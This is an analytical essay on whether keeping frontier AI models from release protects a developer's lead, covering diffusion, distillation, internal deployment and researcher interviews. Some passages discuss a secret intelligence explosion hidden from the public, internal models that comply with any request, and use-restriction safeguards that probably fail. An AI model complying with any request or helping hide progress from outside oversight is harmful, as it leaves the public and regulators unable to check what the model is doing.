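# Does Withholding a Frontier AI Model Preserve Its Developer's Lead?

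## What a lead is, and what withholding a model conceals

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each tries to stay ahead of the others and of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Most frontier models go on sale some months after training ends, but occasionally a developer keeps one for its own staff or shares it with only a few partners. Withholding means keeping a trained model from general release, whether or not the developer has announced it or its staff use it. People who follow the industry disagree about whether withholding protects a developer's lead over rivals, partly because "lead" can refer to several quantities.

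"Frontier" is a relative term, so models drop out of the category as better ones arrive. California's SB 53 uses a fixed test instead. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the statute, describes a frontier model as one that has general output, adapts to a wide range of tasks, and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train on a broad data set. The count includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. A model that passes this test will still pass it as the field advances. That suits a regulator, but the relative sense is more useful for deciding who is ahead.

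### Weights, outputs and know-how

A developer that has trained a frontier model holds three separable things. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The outputs are whatever the model produces in use, such as text, code or worked reasoning. The know-how is what the developer learned about algorithms, selecting and preparing data, and the training recipe, meaning the sequence of steps and settings that worked. An algorithmic insight is a single piece of know-how, a method that gets more capability from the same computing power and data.

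A company can part with one of these and keep the rest. Companies usually sell outputs and keep both the weights and the know-how. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, but the developer may still keep its data and recipe private. A researcher who changes employers leaves the weights behind but takes much of the know-how.

Model weights are easier to guard than algorithmic insights. A developer can keep weights on a small number of secured servers, but insights sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a conversation or a visible screen is enough to leak one. It counts 44 ways of attacking such secrets and recommends compartmentalisation, which lets each employee see only what their work requires. The stricter levels of protection substantially restrict ordinary research practice,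 so a company that guards its insights closely slows its own work. RAND equates improvements in algorithmic efficiency with a roughly threefold gain in effective computing power each year. By that figure, a rival that obtained a year's worth of insights could get by with about a third of the chips.

### Time lead and capability gap

The time lead is the number of months a rival takes to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is how much better the leader's model is than the rival's at the same moment, measured on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the ECI by combining a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score.

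The capability gap can change while the time lead stays the same. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the leader stands at 100 points and a rival at 94, and that both gain 2 points a month. The rival will reach 100 in three months, so the time lead is three months and the capability gap is 6 points. If both instead gained 6 points a month and the rival were still three months behind, the gap would be 18 points. At a steady pace, the gap equals the monthly rate of progress multiplied by the time lead.

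Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that as progress speeds up, the same delay in months hides a larger difference in ability between a company's private and public models. *How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research essay on what employees of AI companies know before outsiders do, similarly argues that two months of inside information is worth more when progress is faster.

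So far the example simply assumes that the rival stays three months behind. What holds it there is diffusion, the spread of capabilities and know-how from one developer to others by any route. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a simple equation for this, for a leading and a following country, and it carries over to companies. The follower's monthly gain is the sum of what its own research yields and a fixed fraction, δ, of the capability gap:

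follower's monthly gain = own research + δ × (leader − follower)

A larger gap gives the follower more to copy, so the follower moves faster. If research speeds are constant (a simplification, since research accelerates in the original model), the gap stops changing when the follower gains as many points each month as the leader. It settles at (r − s)/δ, where r is the leader's monthly gain in points, s is the monthly gain from the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. With r = 2, s = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the gap settles at 6 points and the time lead at three months, as in the example. Tripling both research speeds widens the gap to 18 points but leaves the time lead at three months.

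Withholding might slow diffusion or speed up the leader, and the equation gives different results for each. If withholding slows diffusion, so that δ falls to 0.1 at the original speeds, the gap doubles to 12 points and the time lead to six months. If it instead lets the leader alone work three times faster without slowing diffusion, the gap grows to 26 points but the time lead grows only to a little over four months. In this simplified version, the time lead never exceeds 1/δ, which is five months at the original rate of diffusion, however fast the leader becomes. The capability gap has no ceiling. These numbers are made up, but they show how someone who expects a lead of a few months and someone who expects an enormous lead may both be right, if the first is measuring time and the second capability.

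The lead that customers see can differ from the real one, because outsiders can test only the models they have access to. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. If one developer finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while another finishes an equal one in April and releases it in May, the second appears to be a month ahead when it was three months behind. Withholding a model therefore also conceals the size of the lead. A commercial lead, in customers and revenue, is separate from a lead in capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has repeatedly given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. A company can lose customers this way and still have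 the best model.

### Four degrees of withholding

In the mildest form of withholding, the developer sells access to the model to anyone but keeps the weights and the training method secret. Most commercial frontier models are in this position, so the case matters mainly as a baseline. A company can also release a weaker version of its best model. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected developers to train a large base model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs.

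A developer can also give access only to selected partners. Project Glasswing, the subject of *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), gave a small group of large US firms a frontier model for finding software flaws, under terms that barred Chinese and Russian firms. With this kind of access, outputs leave the company but go only to known customers whom the developer can watch.

A developer may also announce a model without releasing it. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers reported in August that the company would not release it for months. Rivals learn from such an announcement what is achievable, and they sometimes learn more because the developer publishes detailed benchmark scores for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

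A wholly secret model is one that outsiders do not know exists. Most models are secret for a while. OpenAI, for example, reported spending six months on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Keeping a model secret for longer is harder. The interviewed researchers mentioned insiders who leak milestones, a culture of boasting about capabilities, and pressure to earn back high training costs. Still, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release.

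A developer can keep a model secret from rivals and still report on it to the state. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own frontier models internally and to send summaries to a state office, and the Legislature exempted those reports from the public records law. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found no mechanism for the state to verify the reports independently. A model that never leaves the company generates none of the user reports, press coverage and outside analysis that a product on the market does.

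### The routes by which rivals catch up

A fast follower is a developer that reproduces a new capability soon after another has shown it, usually at lower cost. In principle, it has six routes. The first is hiring a rival's staff, who bring know-how that no document contains. Economists call this "learning by hiring", according to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), and trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge and skill, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The second is picking up ideas from publications and rumour. The third is rediscovery, in which a rival independently reaches an insight that another developer kept secret. The fourth is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. The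 fifth is theft of weights or know-how; in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained details of how its researchers design models. The sixth is simply knowing that a capability is possible, which tells a rival where to spend its effort. The table marks only how withholding affects each route, not how strong the route is or how other protections, such as better security, affect it. By this reckoning, withholding completely closes only two routes: distillation, once nobody outside can query the model, and knowledge that the capability exists, for as long as the secret holds.

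| Route | What the rival gains | Released, method hidden | Selected partners | Announced, unreleased | Wholly secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff moves | Know-how | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Published or rumoured ideas | Know-how | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Rediscovery | Know-how | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Distillation | Outputs | Open | Narrowed | Blocked | Blocked |
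| Theft | Weights or know-how | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Knowing that a thing is possible | A direction for research | Open | Open | Open | Blocked until a leak |

### Using a withheld model in-house

A developer may use a model internally without selling it. This is usually called internal deployment, but definitions vary. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) objects that this leaves out models that a company both sells and uses for its own sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The wider definition is better for questions about leads: internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own company,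 including for AI research, whether or not customers can buy it.

Even a released model can be worth more to its developer than to anyone else. Kwon and Casper describe internal versions that comply with any request, including those the public version would refuse, and that may have access to private code and permission to launch training runs. A rival that buys the public product does not get these advantages.

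Release and in-house use are separate decisions, and a developer can restrict either. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on Amodei's essay, Anthropic has begun a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors, though safety and security research may go ahead. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on the whole industry. Patel would link the two decisions by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

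The reason for such proposals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. Even without it, an internal model may still give its developer a research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it. This is different from the productivity of individual employees. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff became on average four times as productive with an early Mythos model, but experiments also take computing power, which does not increase when staff work faster. In-house use does seem to be large. In a leaked letter, the investment firm Situational Awareness puts Anthropic's own share of all Claude use at roughly a third, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. This is an investor's estimate, not a disclosure by Anthropic, and Patel cites it in a passage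 quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026).

The three main views of withholding differ on how the value of this private use compares with what leaks anyway and what the developer loses by delaying release. The first is that secrecy gains the developer only a few months, because some know-how escapes by routes that withholding leaves open and rivals soon discover the rest themselves. The second is that exclusive use makes the lead grow, because a developer whose best model does AI research gets its next model sooner than rivals without a comparable model. Stix and colleagues call this dynamic "winner takes all". The third is that withholding a model gives the lead away, because the developer forgoes customers, revenue and experience of real use while its rivals catch up and sell what they have.

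Amodei's account of Mythos partly reflects this last view. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026, allowed only a small group of cyber-defence partners to use them, and put them on general release in June. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic had the models throughout those months, so the delay certainly shortened its lead in what customers could buy. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the delay also shortened its lead in what it could build.

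## The view that secrecy buys only a few months

People who expect little from secrecy think that a developer's rivals are close behind it and working on the same problems, so they will discover most of what it hides without any help from its model.

1. The leading developers read the same research, buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of people.
2. Many teams therefore try the same next ideas at about the same time, and what one team hides another is likely to find.
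3. When a developer shows that something works, rivals learn where to look and can commit money and staff to it.
4. Copying costs less than discovering, because the copier avoids most of the failed attempts.
5. A secret therefore has a short life, and a developer that keeps one gains only the months its rivals need to find or copy it.

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who has advised the White House on AI, makes the early steps of this argument in *Model capabilities and four minute mile*. He asks why the best models are always so close in ability, and compares their developers to runners. Nobody ran a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did in 1954, and by Krishnan's count five more runners did it within two years. He attributes the closeness of the models to intense competition, a similar pool of ideas, and roughly equal access to money and computing infrastructure. His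 example is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 as the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), and which several other developers soon followed with their own.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at the Chinese company Tencent, relies on the third step. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes the Beijing summit where he spoke in January 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he expected Chinese teams to catch up quickly once someone had shown that a technical approach worked, and even to do better in some areas.

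Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, stated this view most directly in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He called the advantages of closed development "temporary" and said that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. But he also said that replication takes time and money, and he estimated that Chinese developers then needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed half of that gap to model design and training methods and half to inefficient use of data. Both are matters of know-how, so the leaders still had a considerable advantage from knowledge that others lacked.

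*Thoughts on the weapon of openness* argues separately that an organisation can work as well or better in secret for a short time, but that secrecy eventually makes it less effective and more corrupt. If so, a secret would lose value even if no rival discovered it.

### The "no moat" memo of 2023

The best-known statement of the view is now history. In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a document inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) identified him as the author. The leaked text appeared in May in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, whose publishers, the research firm SemiAnalysis, said they disagreed with it. (This is Dylan Patel, not Dwarkesh Patel, who wants companies to release their secret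 models.)

Sernau's evidence came from the weeks after the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked, when hobbyists and university groups began adapting it. One group spent about $300 training Vicuna, and another spent about $100 on Koala, which users liked at least as much as ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce" and that keeping secrets was pointless while its senior researchers kept leaving for competitors. He predicted that open-source models would eventually overtake OpenAI's unless OpenAI became more open.

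Sernau was right that the gap between open-weight and closed models would be short, but open-weight models have not closed it, although they have improved greatly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average in October 2025 and by four months, or 8 ECI points, in the first months of 2026. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026.

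His examples also depended on what the leading companies had made available. The hobbyists started from Meta's weights, and Vicuna's makers trained it partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Neither would have been available if Meta and OpenAI had kept their models in-house. The memo is therefore good evidence that people can copy a released model cheaply, but weak evidence about how quickly they would match an unreleased one.

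The same limitation applies to the Linux Foundation's *We Have No Moat*, a later restatement by an organisation that promotes open-source software. It lists five open-source competitors to Deep Research, a type of product that searches the web and writes a report, but their makers could all see what the product did.

### Whitfill's shortcut

Parker Whitfill uses the idea that copying is cheap to argue against the expectation that recursive self-improvement will secure a lead. In his example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps train GPT-7, which helps train GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower now has the best model and has spent far less on research, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

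This goes further than distillation, which only copies some of what the stronger model can do. Whitfill's follower uses the stronger model as a researcher to help find new methods, which could take the follower past the leader.

In response to the suggestion that OpenAI could ban its model from helping competitors, Whitfill asks whether anyone has explained how it could do so, legally or technically. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it looks for attempts at distillation and closes the accounts responsible. In June 2026 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, criticized Anthropic in a post quoted by Willison (2026), claiming that it was using its top model for frontier AI research and had said it would "sabotage" others who tried. A ban on helping competitors is probably harder to enforce than a ban on distillation, since a request to speed up a training program looks much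 like any other programming job.

Withholding avoids the enforcement problem, because a follower cannot use GPT-8 if OpenAI never sells it. People who replied to Whitfill expected developers to do roughly this and to sell weaker or more specialised models. If automated research takes a lot of computing power, a developer could also limit how much customers use a model. Whitfill's scenario is therefore a reason to withhold a model rather than evidence that withholding fails. However, a follower that stole the weights could still take the shortcut.

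Releasing a model does not automatically put the follower ahead. Suppose a developer uses a model in-house for four months before selling it, and building the next one takes six months. The developer will finish two months after the sale begins, and the follower six months after it. To finish first, the follower has to work much faster, perhaps by buying more chips with the money it saved on research.

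Withholding a model also protects its developer only until someone else sells one as good. If the second-best developer is four months behind and sells everything it makes, a follower can buy an equivalent of the withheld model four months later. In the case of Whitfill's shortcut, the value of withholding therefore depends on how far ahead the developer is of the nearest competitor that sells its models.

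### Keeping an intelligence explosion secret

Participants in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, considered whether a company could secretly bring about an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress caused by AI systems automating AI research. The original poster thought this somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about. A large human workforce leaks information, but AI workers cannot leave the company, and their employer can monitor everything they do and erase their memories. A few senior scientists might direct thousands of them.

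If the writer is right, the first step of the diffusion argument becomes weaker, because ideas currently spread between companies partly through people. Shawn Wang, a podcast host and entrepreneur interviewed in Schneider and Hauser (2024), *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, said that ideas spread because researchers meet at San Francisco parties and change jobs. A company that did most of its research with AI workers would have fewer people who could spread its ideas in these ways.

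One commenter replied that the evidence so far was against secrecy. The commenter expected many competitors and cheap models that could do much of the work of expensive ones, and had heard that some Chinese developers prefer to stay a step or two behind because copying is far cheaper. The post's writer answered that perhaps three companies might attempt an intelligence explosion at once, and that this did not change the argument.

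The post and the commenter were partly discussing different things, since the post was about whether the public would notice and the commenter was asking whether the lead would be worth much. A company could hide its progress completely and still have two rivals secretly at the same level. The commenter's point matters more for the question of leads, but the evidence for it comes from companies where people do most of the research, and the point might not hold where AI systems do.

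### Rivals with fewer chips

A rival can find a hidden method only if it has enough computing power to test ideas. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines developers that have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho asks whether companies with less computing power can make up the difference by using their chips more efficiently. He points out that a technique can close the gap only if it helps the poorer company much more than the richer one.

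The poorer company might invent better methods, but Ho doubts that it will do so faster than richer ones. Developers spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, so richer companies can run more of them, and they can also pay more for talent. Modern large language models and reasoning models both came from OpenAI and Google. This counts against the second step, at least for companies with few chips.

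A lagging developer might instead reproduce the leaders' methods, and Ho finds real support for the diffusion view in such cases. In 2021 a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, published an imitation called RoseTTAFold within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and may have used about half the computing power. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1's release. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Ho has also heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

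In both cases the leader had already shown its result, so the cases are evidence for the third step but say little about independent rediscovery. Ho notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its real lead longer than the one calculated from public dates. Outsiders cannot tell how long that lead would have lasted if OpenAI had announced nothing.

Ho thinks that copying makes up for much less than a tenfold difference in computing power. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so even with copying they still have to find out for themselves what works. The leaders also copy the followers, who often publish their methods. USCC's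 *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that some advances by Chinese laboratories are now standard across the industry.

Ho thinks distillation is the technique that helps poorer companies most. He guesses, from patchy evidence, that it lets them get close to the leaders' general ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. But he adds that withholding a model would make distillation hard.

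People on both sides of the US-China contest agree that chips matter. According to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026), Liang told investors in May 2026 that computing power was the only thing keeping China's top laboratories from catching their US peers. Anthropic agrees, saying that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in US export controls. Both have an interest in the claim, since Liang was addressing investors and Anthropic objects to the loopholes. Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told the Beijing summit that the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the US leaders within three to five years was below 20%. Yao, the optimist, also warned that China would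 have to overcome hardware bottlenecks to lead.

The first step of the argument therefore fits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic better than it fits their Chinese competitors. Yet open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind on Epoch AI's index. RAND estimates that better algorithms multiply effective computing power about threefold a year, which would make a tenfold shortage of chips equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Copying and distillation are the obvious candidates to explain why the lag is much shorter, although the real shortage may be smaller for the best Chinese developers, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

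### Many short-lived secrets

A lead can last even if each secret is short-lived, as long as the leader keeps finding new ones. Suppose that each algorithmic insight stays secret for four months and that insights arrive at RAND's estimated rate. The leader will always have four months of insights that its rivals lack, equivalent to having about 1.4 times their effective computing power. If the leader's research produced insights three times as fast, the same four months would be equivalent to having three times their effective computing power. The time lead would still be four months, as predicted in the fifth step.

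The time lead could also grow if rivals could not keep up with the flow of leaked ideas. Their main obstacle would be the experiments needed to find out which methods are worth including, since one training run can take in many at once. A company short of computing power might still be testing one batch of ideas when the next one leaked.

Whether leaders can find insights that quickly depends largely on how much their own models help with research. In April 2026 Ho judged that the gains from using the best AI systems for AI research were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", though he expected that to change within a few years. If it does, he thinks the capability gap could widen even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

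## The view that exclusive use of a withheld model makes a lead last

The second view of withholding rests on the possibility that AI models will do much of the work of AI research. Its supporters argue that a developer can use its best model to write training code, prepare data and run experiments for the next one, which then arrives sooner. That model is better at research, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Selling the best model would give competitors the same help, whereas withholding it limits them to whatever weaker models they can build or buy.

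Suppose, using invented numbers, that people working without AI need 12 months to build each new generation of model. First-generation models cut that to 8 months, second-generation models to 5 and third-generation models to 3. The leader finishes its first model in month 0, and its rival needs four more months of unaided work to finish an equivalent. The companies are otherwise identical and learn nothing from each other. If the leader withholds its models, the rival can speed up only after finishing its own, whereas if the leader sells each model on the day training ends, the rival can start using it immediately.

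| Model | Leader finishes | Rival finishes if the leader withholds | Rival finishes if the leader sells at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 2.7 |
| Second | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 9.7 |
| Third | Month 13 | Month 17 | Month 14 |

In this example, if the leader sells, its lead shrinks to one month by the third model. The rival always has the same amount of work left to do, but each better model it buys lets it finish that work faster. If the leader withholds, the lead stays at four months, because the rival's own models speed it up in the same way four months later. But the capability gap widens, because research accelerates and the leader makes more progress in those four months. The leader would finish its fourth model in month 16, before the rival had finished its third.

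### A weak claim and a strong one

The example leaves out diffusion. Suppose new hires, rumours and published papers save the rival a month on every model after the first. The leader's four-month lead shrinks to three months with the second model and two with the third, and the rival catches up by the fifth, even though the leader withheld every model.

A developer can gain something from being the only one to use its best model without gaining enough to keep its lead. For the lead to last or grow, from one model to the next, the extra progress that the developer gets from its better model must exceed the progress that diffusion brings its rivals over the same period. Evidence that a model is useful for research supports the claim that exclusive use brings some gain, but it does not establish that the gain is this large.

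The premise could hold if each model sped up research by much more than the last, or if diffusion slowed, for instance because AI systems had replaced the people who carry ideas between companies. It could fail if good ideas became harder to find, if experiments had to wait for chips, or if rivals' own models were nearly as good. Even if the premise holds for capability, the lead in months may stay short, because in the simple equation for diffusion that lead has an upper limit no matter how fast the leader works.

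### AI systems as research staff

In a 2025 report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues argue that a developer gains from exclusive use because the model could supply research labour. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers a frontier developer has. A company could run many copies of a model that did their job, and might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Selling access to such a model might soon look much less profitable than using it. The report cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose median estimate was that AI would fully automate his job by 2029.

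Their phrase "winner takes all" covers two mechanisms. In one, the company with the best automated researchers pulls further ahead. The other, which they quote from the *International AI Safety Report*, depends on sales. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, but answering a query costs a few cents, so a leader can serve a large market cheaply and leave the runner-up at a serious disadvantage. A developer that withholds its model gives up those sales, so only the first mechanism gives a reason to withhold.

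Stix and colleagues also expect developers to conceal how good their models are, and they quote a comparison with wartime codebreakers, whose advantage came from a capability that only a few people had. The comparison is imperfect because codebreakers lose their advantage if the enemy finds out and changes the cipher, while a model that speeds up research still does so after rivals hear of it. The developer needs rivals not to have an equivalent model.

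The report's examples of long in-house use date from before 2025. In one, an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Such cases show that developers sometimes hold models back for months, but they are not evidence on whether a lead compounds, because the models of 2022 could not do research.

AI Frontiers made the argument in August 2025 by asking why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research. At the time, Google was using AI to generate over a quarter of its new code, and its engineers had a coding assistant, trained on the company's private data, that nobody outside could use. Anthropic has since reported a much higher share. According to Scientific American, the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems and that its engineers shipped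 around eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years earlier. But code is only one part of research, and Anthropic said of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet."

A few months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. If so, this supports the claim that the best models are useful research tools, but it weakens the case for a lasting lead. If OpenAI and Anthropic both have such models, neither has exclusive use of that ability.

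Some opponents of withholding also accept the weak claim. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that companies should not delay release unless they also slow development and in-house use, largely because a wide gap between private and public models leaves power in few hands and society unprepared. It nevertheless concedes that other developers can use a released model for their own AI research, or train on its outputs, and that this shrinks the leader's lead. It calls the resulting acceleration of AI research plausibly the biggest drawback of release. This concession carries some weight because it counts against the piece's own recommendation.

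As a compromise, the same writer suggests releasing the model with safeguards that stop customers from using it for frontier AI research. Patel would accept something similar to keep foreign rivals from using American models to improve their own. If such safeguards worked, a developer could sell its model and still be the only one using it for that research. Exclusive use is therefore a reason to withhold the model only to the extent that the safeguards fail, as they probably often would.

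### Why developers might release less

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, opposes withholding but expects developers to do more of it. In his essay of 2 December 2026 he predicts that, by default, the leading developers will stop releasing anything close to the models they use for recursive self-improvement. He argues that a fixed delay conceals more capability as progress accelerates, and he thinks the delay will also get longer because the drawbacks of release are growing and its benefits are shrinking.

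Releasing a model takes work that research does not require. Before the release, the company has to build classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests), design interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with legal and publicity questions. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but that are of little use for AI research, such as making slides or animated videos. This slows work on the next model.

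Another reason to withhold a model is political. Patel thinks AI is probably a year or two away from doing some office jobs from start to finish. If every release then threatened another group of workers, companies might fear a public or government reaction that a model used only inside the company would not provoke in the same way. He also argues that a company would expect to earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling somewhat more use of its current models.

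These arguments about incentives have weak points. AI systems that can speed up research can presumably also help write classifiers and interfaces, so releasing a model might take less work too. Secrecy could also provoke government intervention. One researcher at a frontier company, interviewed in 2025, expected that if a company tried to keep such a model to itself, "the FBI would raid them".

That interview comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the most systematic evidence on what researchers expect. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether companies would publicly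 release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer, three of them because they thought it would vary by company. On a looser question, a larger share, 17 of the 25 participants, expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The table counts the interviews in which each reason came up.

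| Reasons to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of diffusion | 6 | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| | | Value that outside customers add | 4 |
| | | Secrets will spread anyway | 3 |

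A company might keep a model internal even if no competitor would ever use it, because chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One participant, formerly at a frontier company, suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. But a startup founder said that developers have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to show investors. A researcher at a frontier company argued that developers know little about most fields other than AI and would gain more by trading with the rest of the world.

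The interviews support the weak claim much better than the strong one. Twelve participants mentioned competitive advantage, but only six raised the possibility that power would concentrate because whoever automates research first would improve too fast for others to catch up. One former frontier researcher thought the first to do so could gain permanent control over the future of AI. Sixteen interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, and limited computing power came up as a constraint in eleven. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. If they are right, a leader's model would let it test ideas faster but would not reliably help it choose which ones to test.

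Participants at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have first-hand experience of recent progress, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. One author alone devised the categories, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The study is a useful record of what some well-placed people expected in 2025, but it cannot establish how much exclusive use adds to a lead.

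### "Closing the loop"

Anthropic described the value of automated research to investors in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the full text and concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. By his account, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

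A prospectus lists risks partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so this warning is not necessarily a forecast. Still, Anthropic probably would not describe something so controversial as essential unless its managers believed it. The warning also implies that rivals may close the loop. In that case Anthropic would need to use its models for research just to keep up, and exclusive use would not give it the growing lead described in the strong claim.

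Anthropic also told investors that it has to keep releasing models. According to a draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed before the public filing, new releases drive usage and revenue, and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them is necessary to remain competitive (The Indian Express, *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). This fits with closing the loop if the company uses each model in-house for some weeks or months before selling it, but not with keeping the best models private indefinitely.

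Anthropic's finances probably also require it to sell something close to its best work, however valuable its private models are to it. Mowshowitz notes that the company still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it could afford to delay a release for a while. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026.

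Anthropic is trialling a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, which gives up a little of the advantage. Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who thinks companies should stop the race to superintelligence altogether, finds the promise hopelessly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of recursive self-improvement, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. In the invented example, a leader that waited half a month per model would take eight models to lose a four-month lead to a rival that did not wait. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model for research during the wait.

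Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as having told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did, but that other measures to slow the pace had to apply across the industry. This reluctance to slow down alone suggests that its managers value early in-house use, since they would otherwise lose little by waiting longer. A company might also have other reasons for not slowing down alone, such as the risk of losing staff or customers.

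### From a company's lead to a country's

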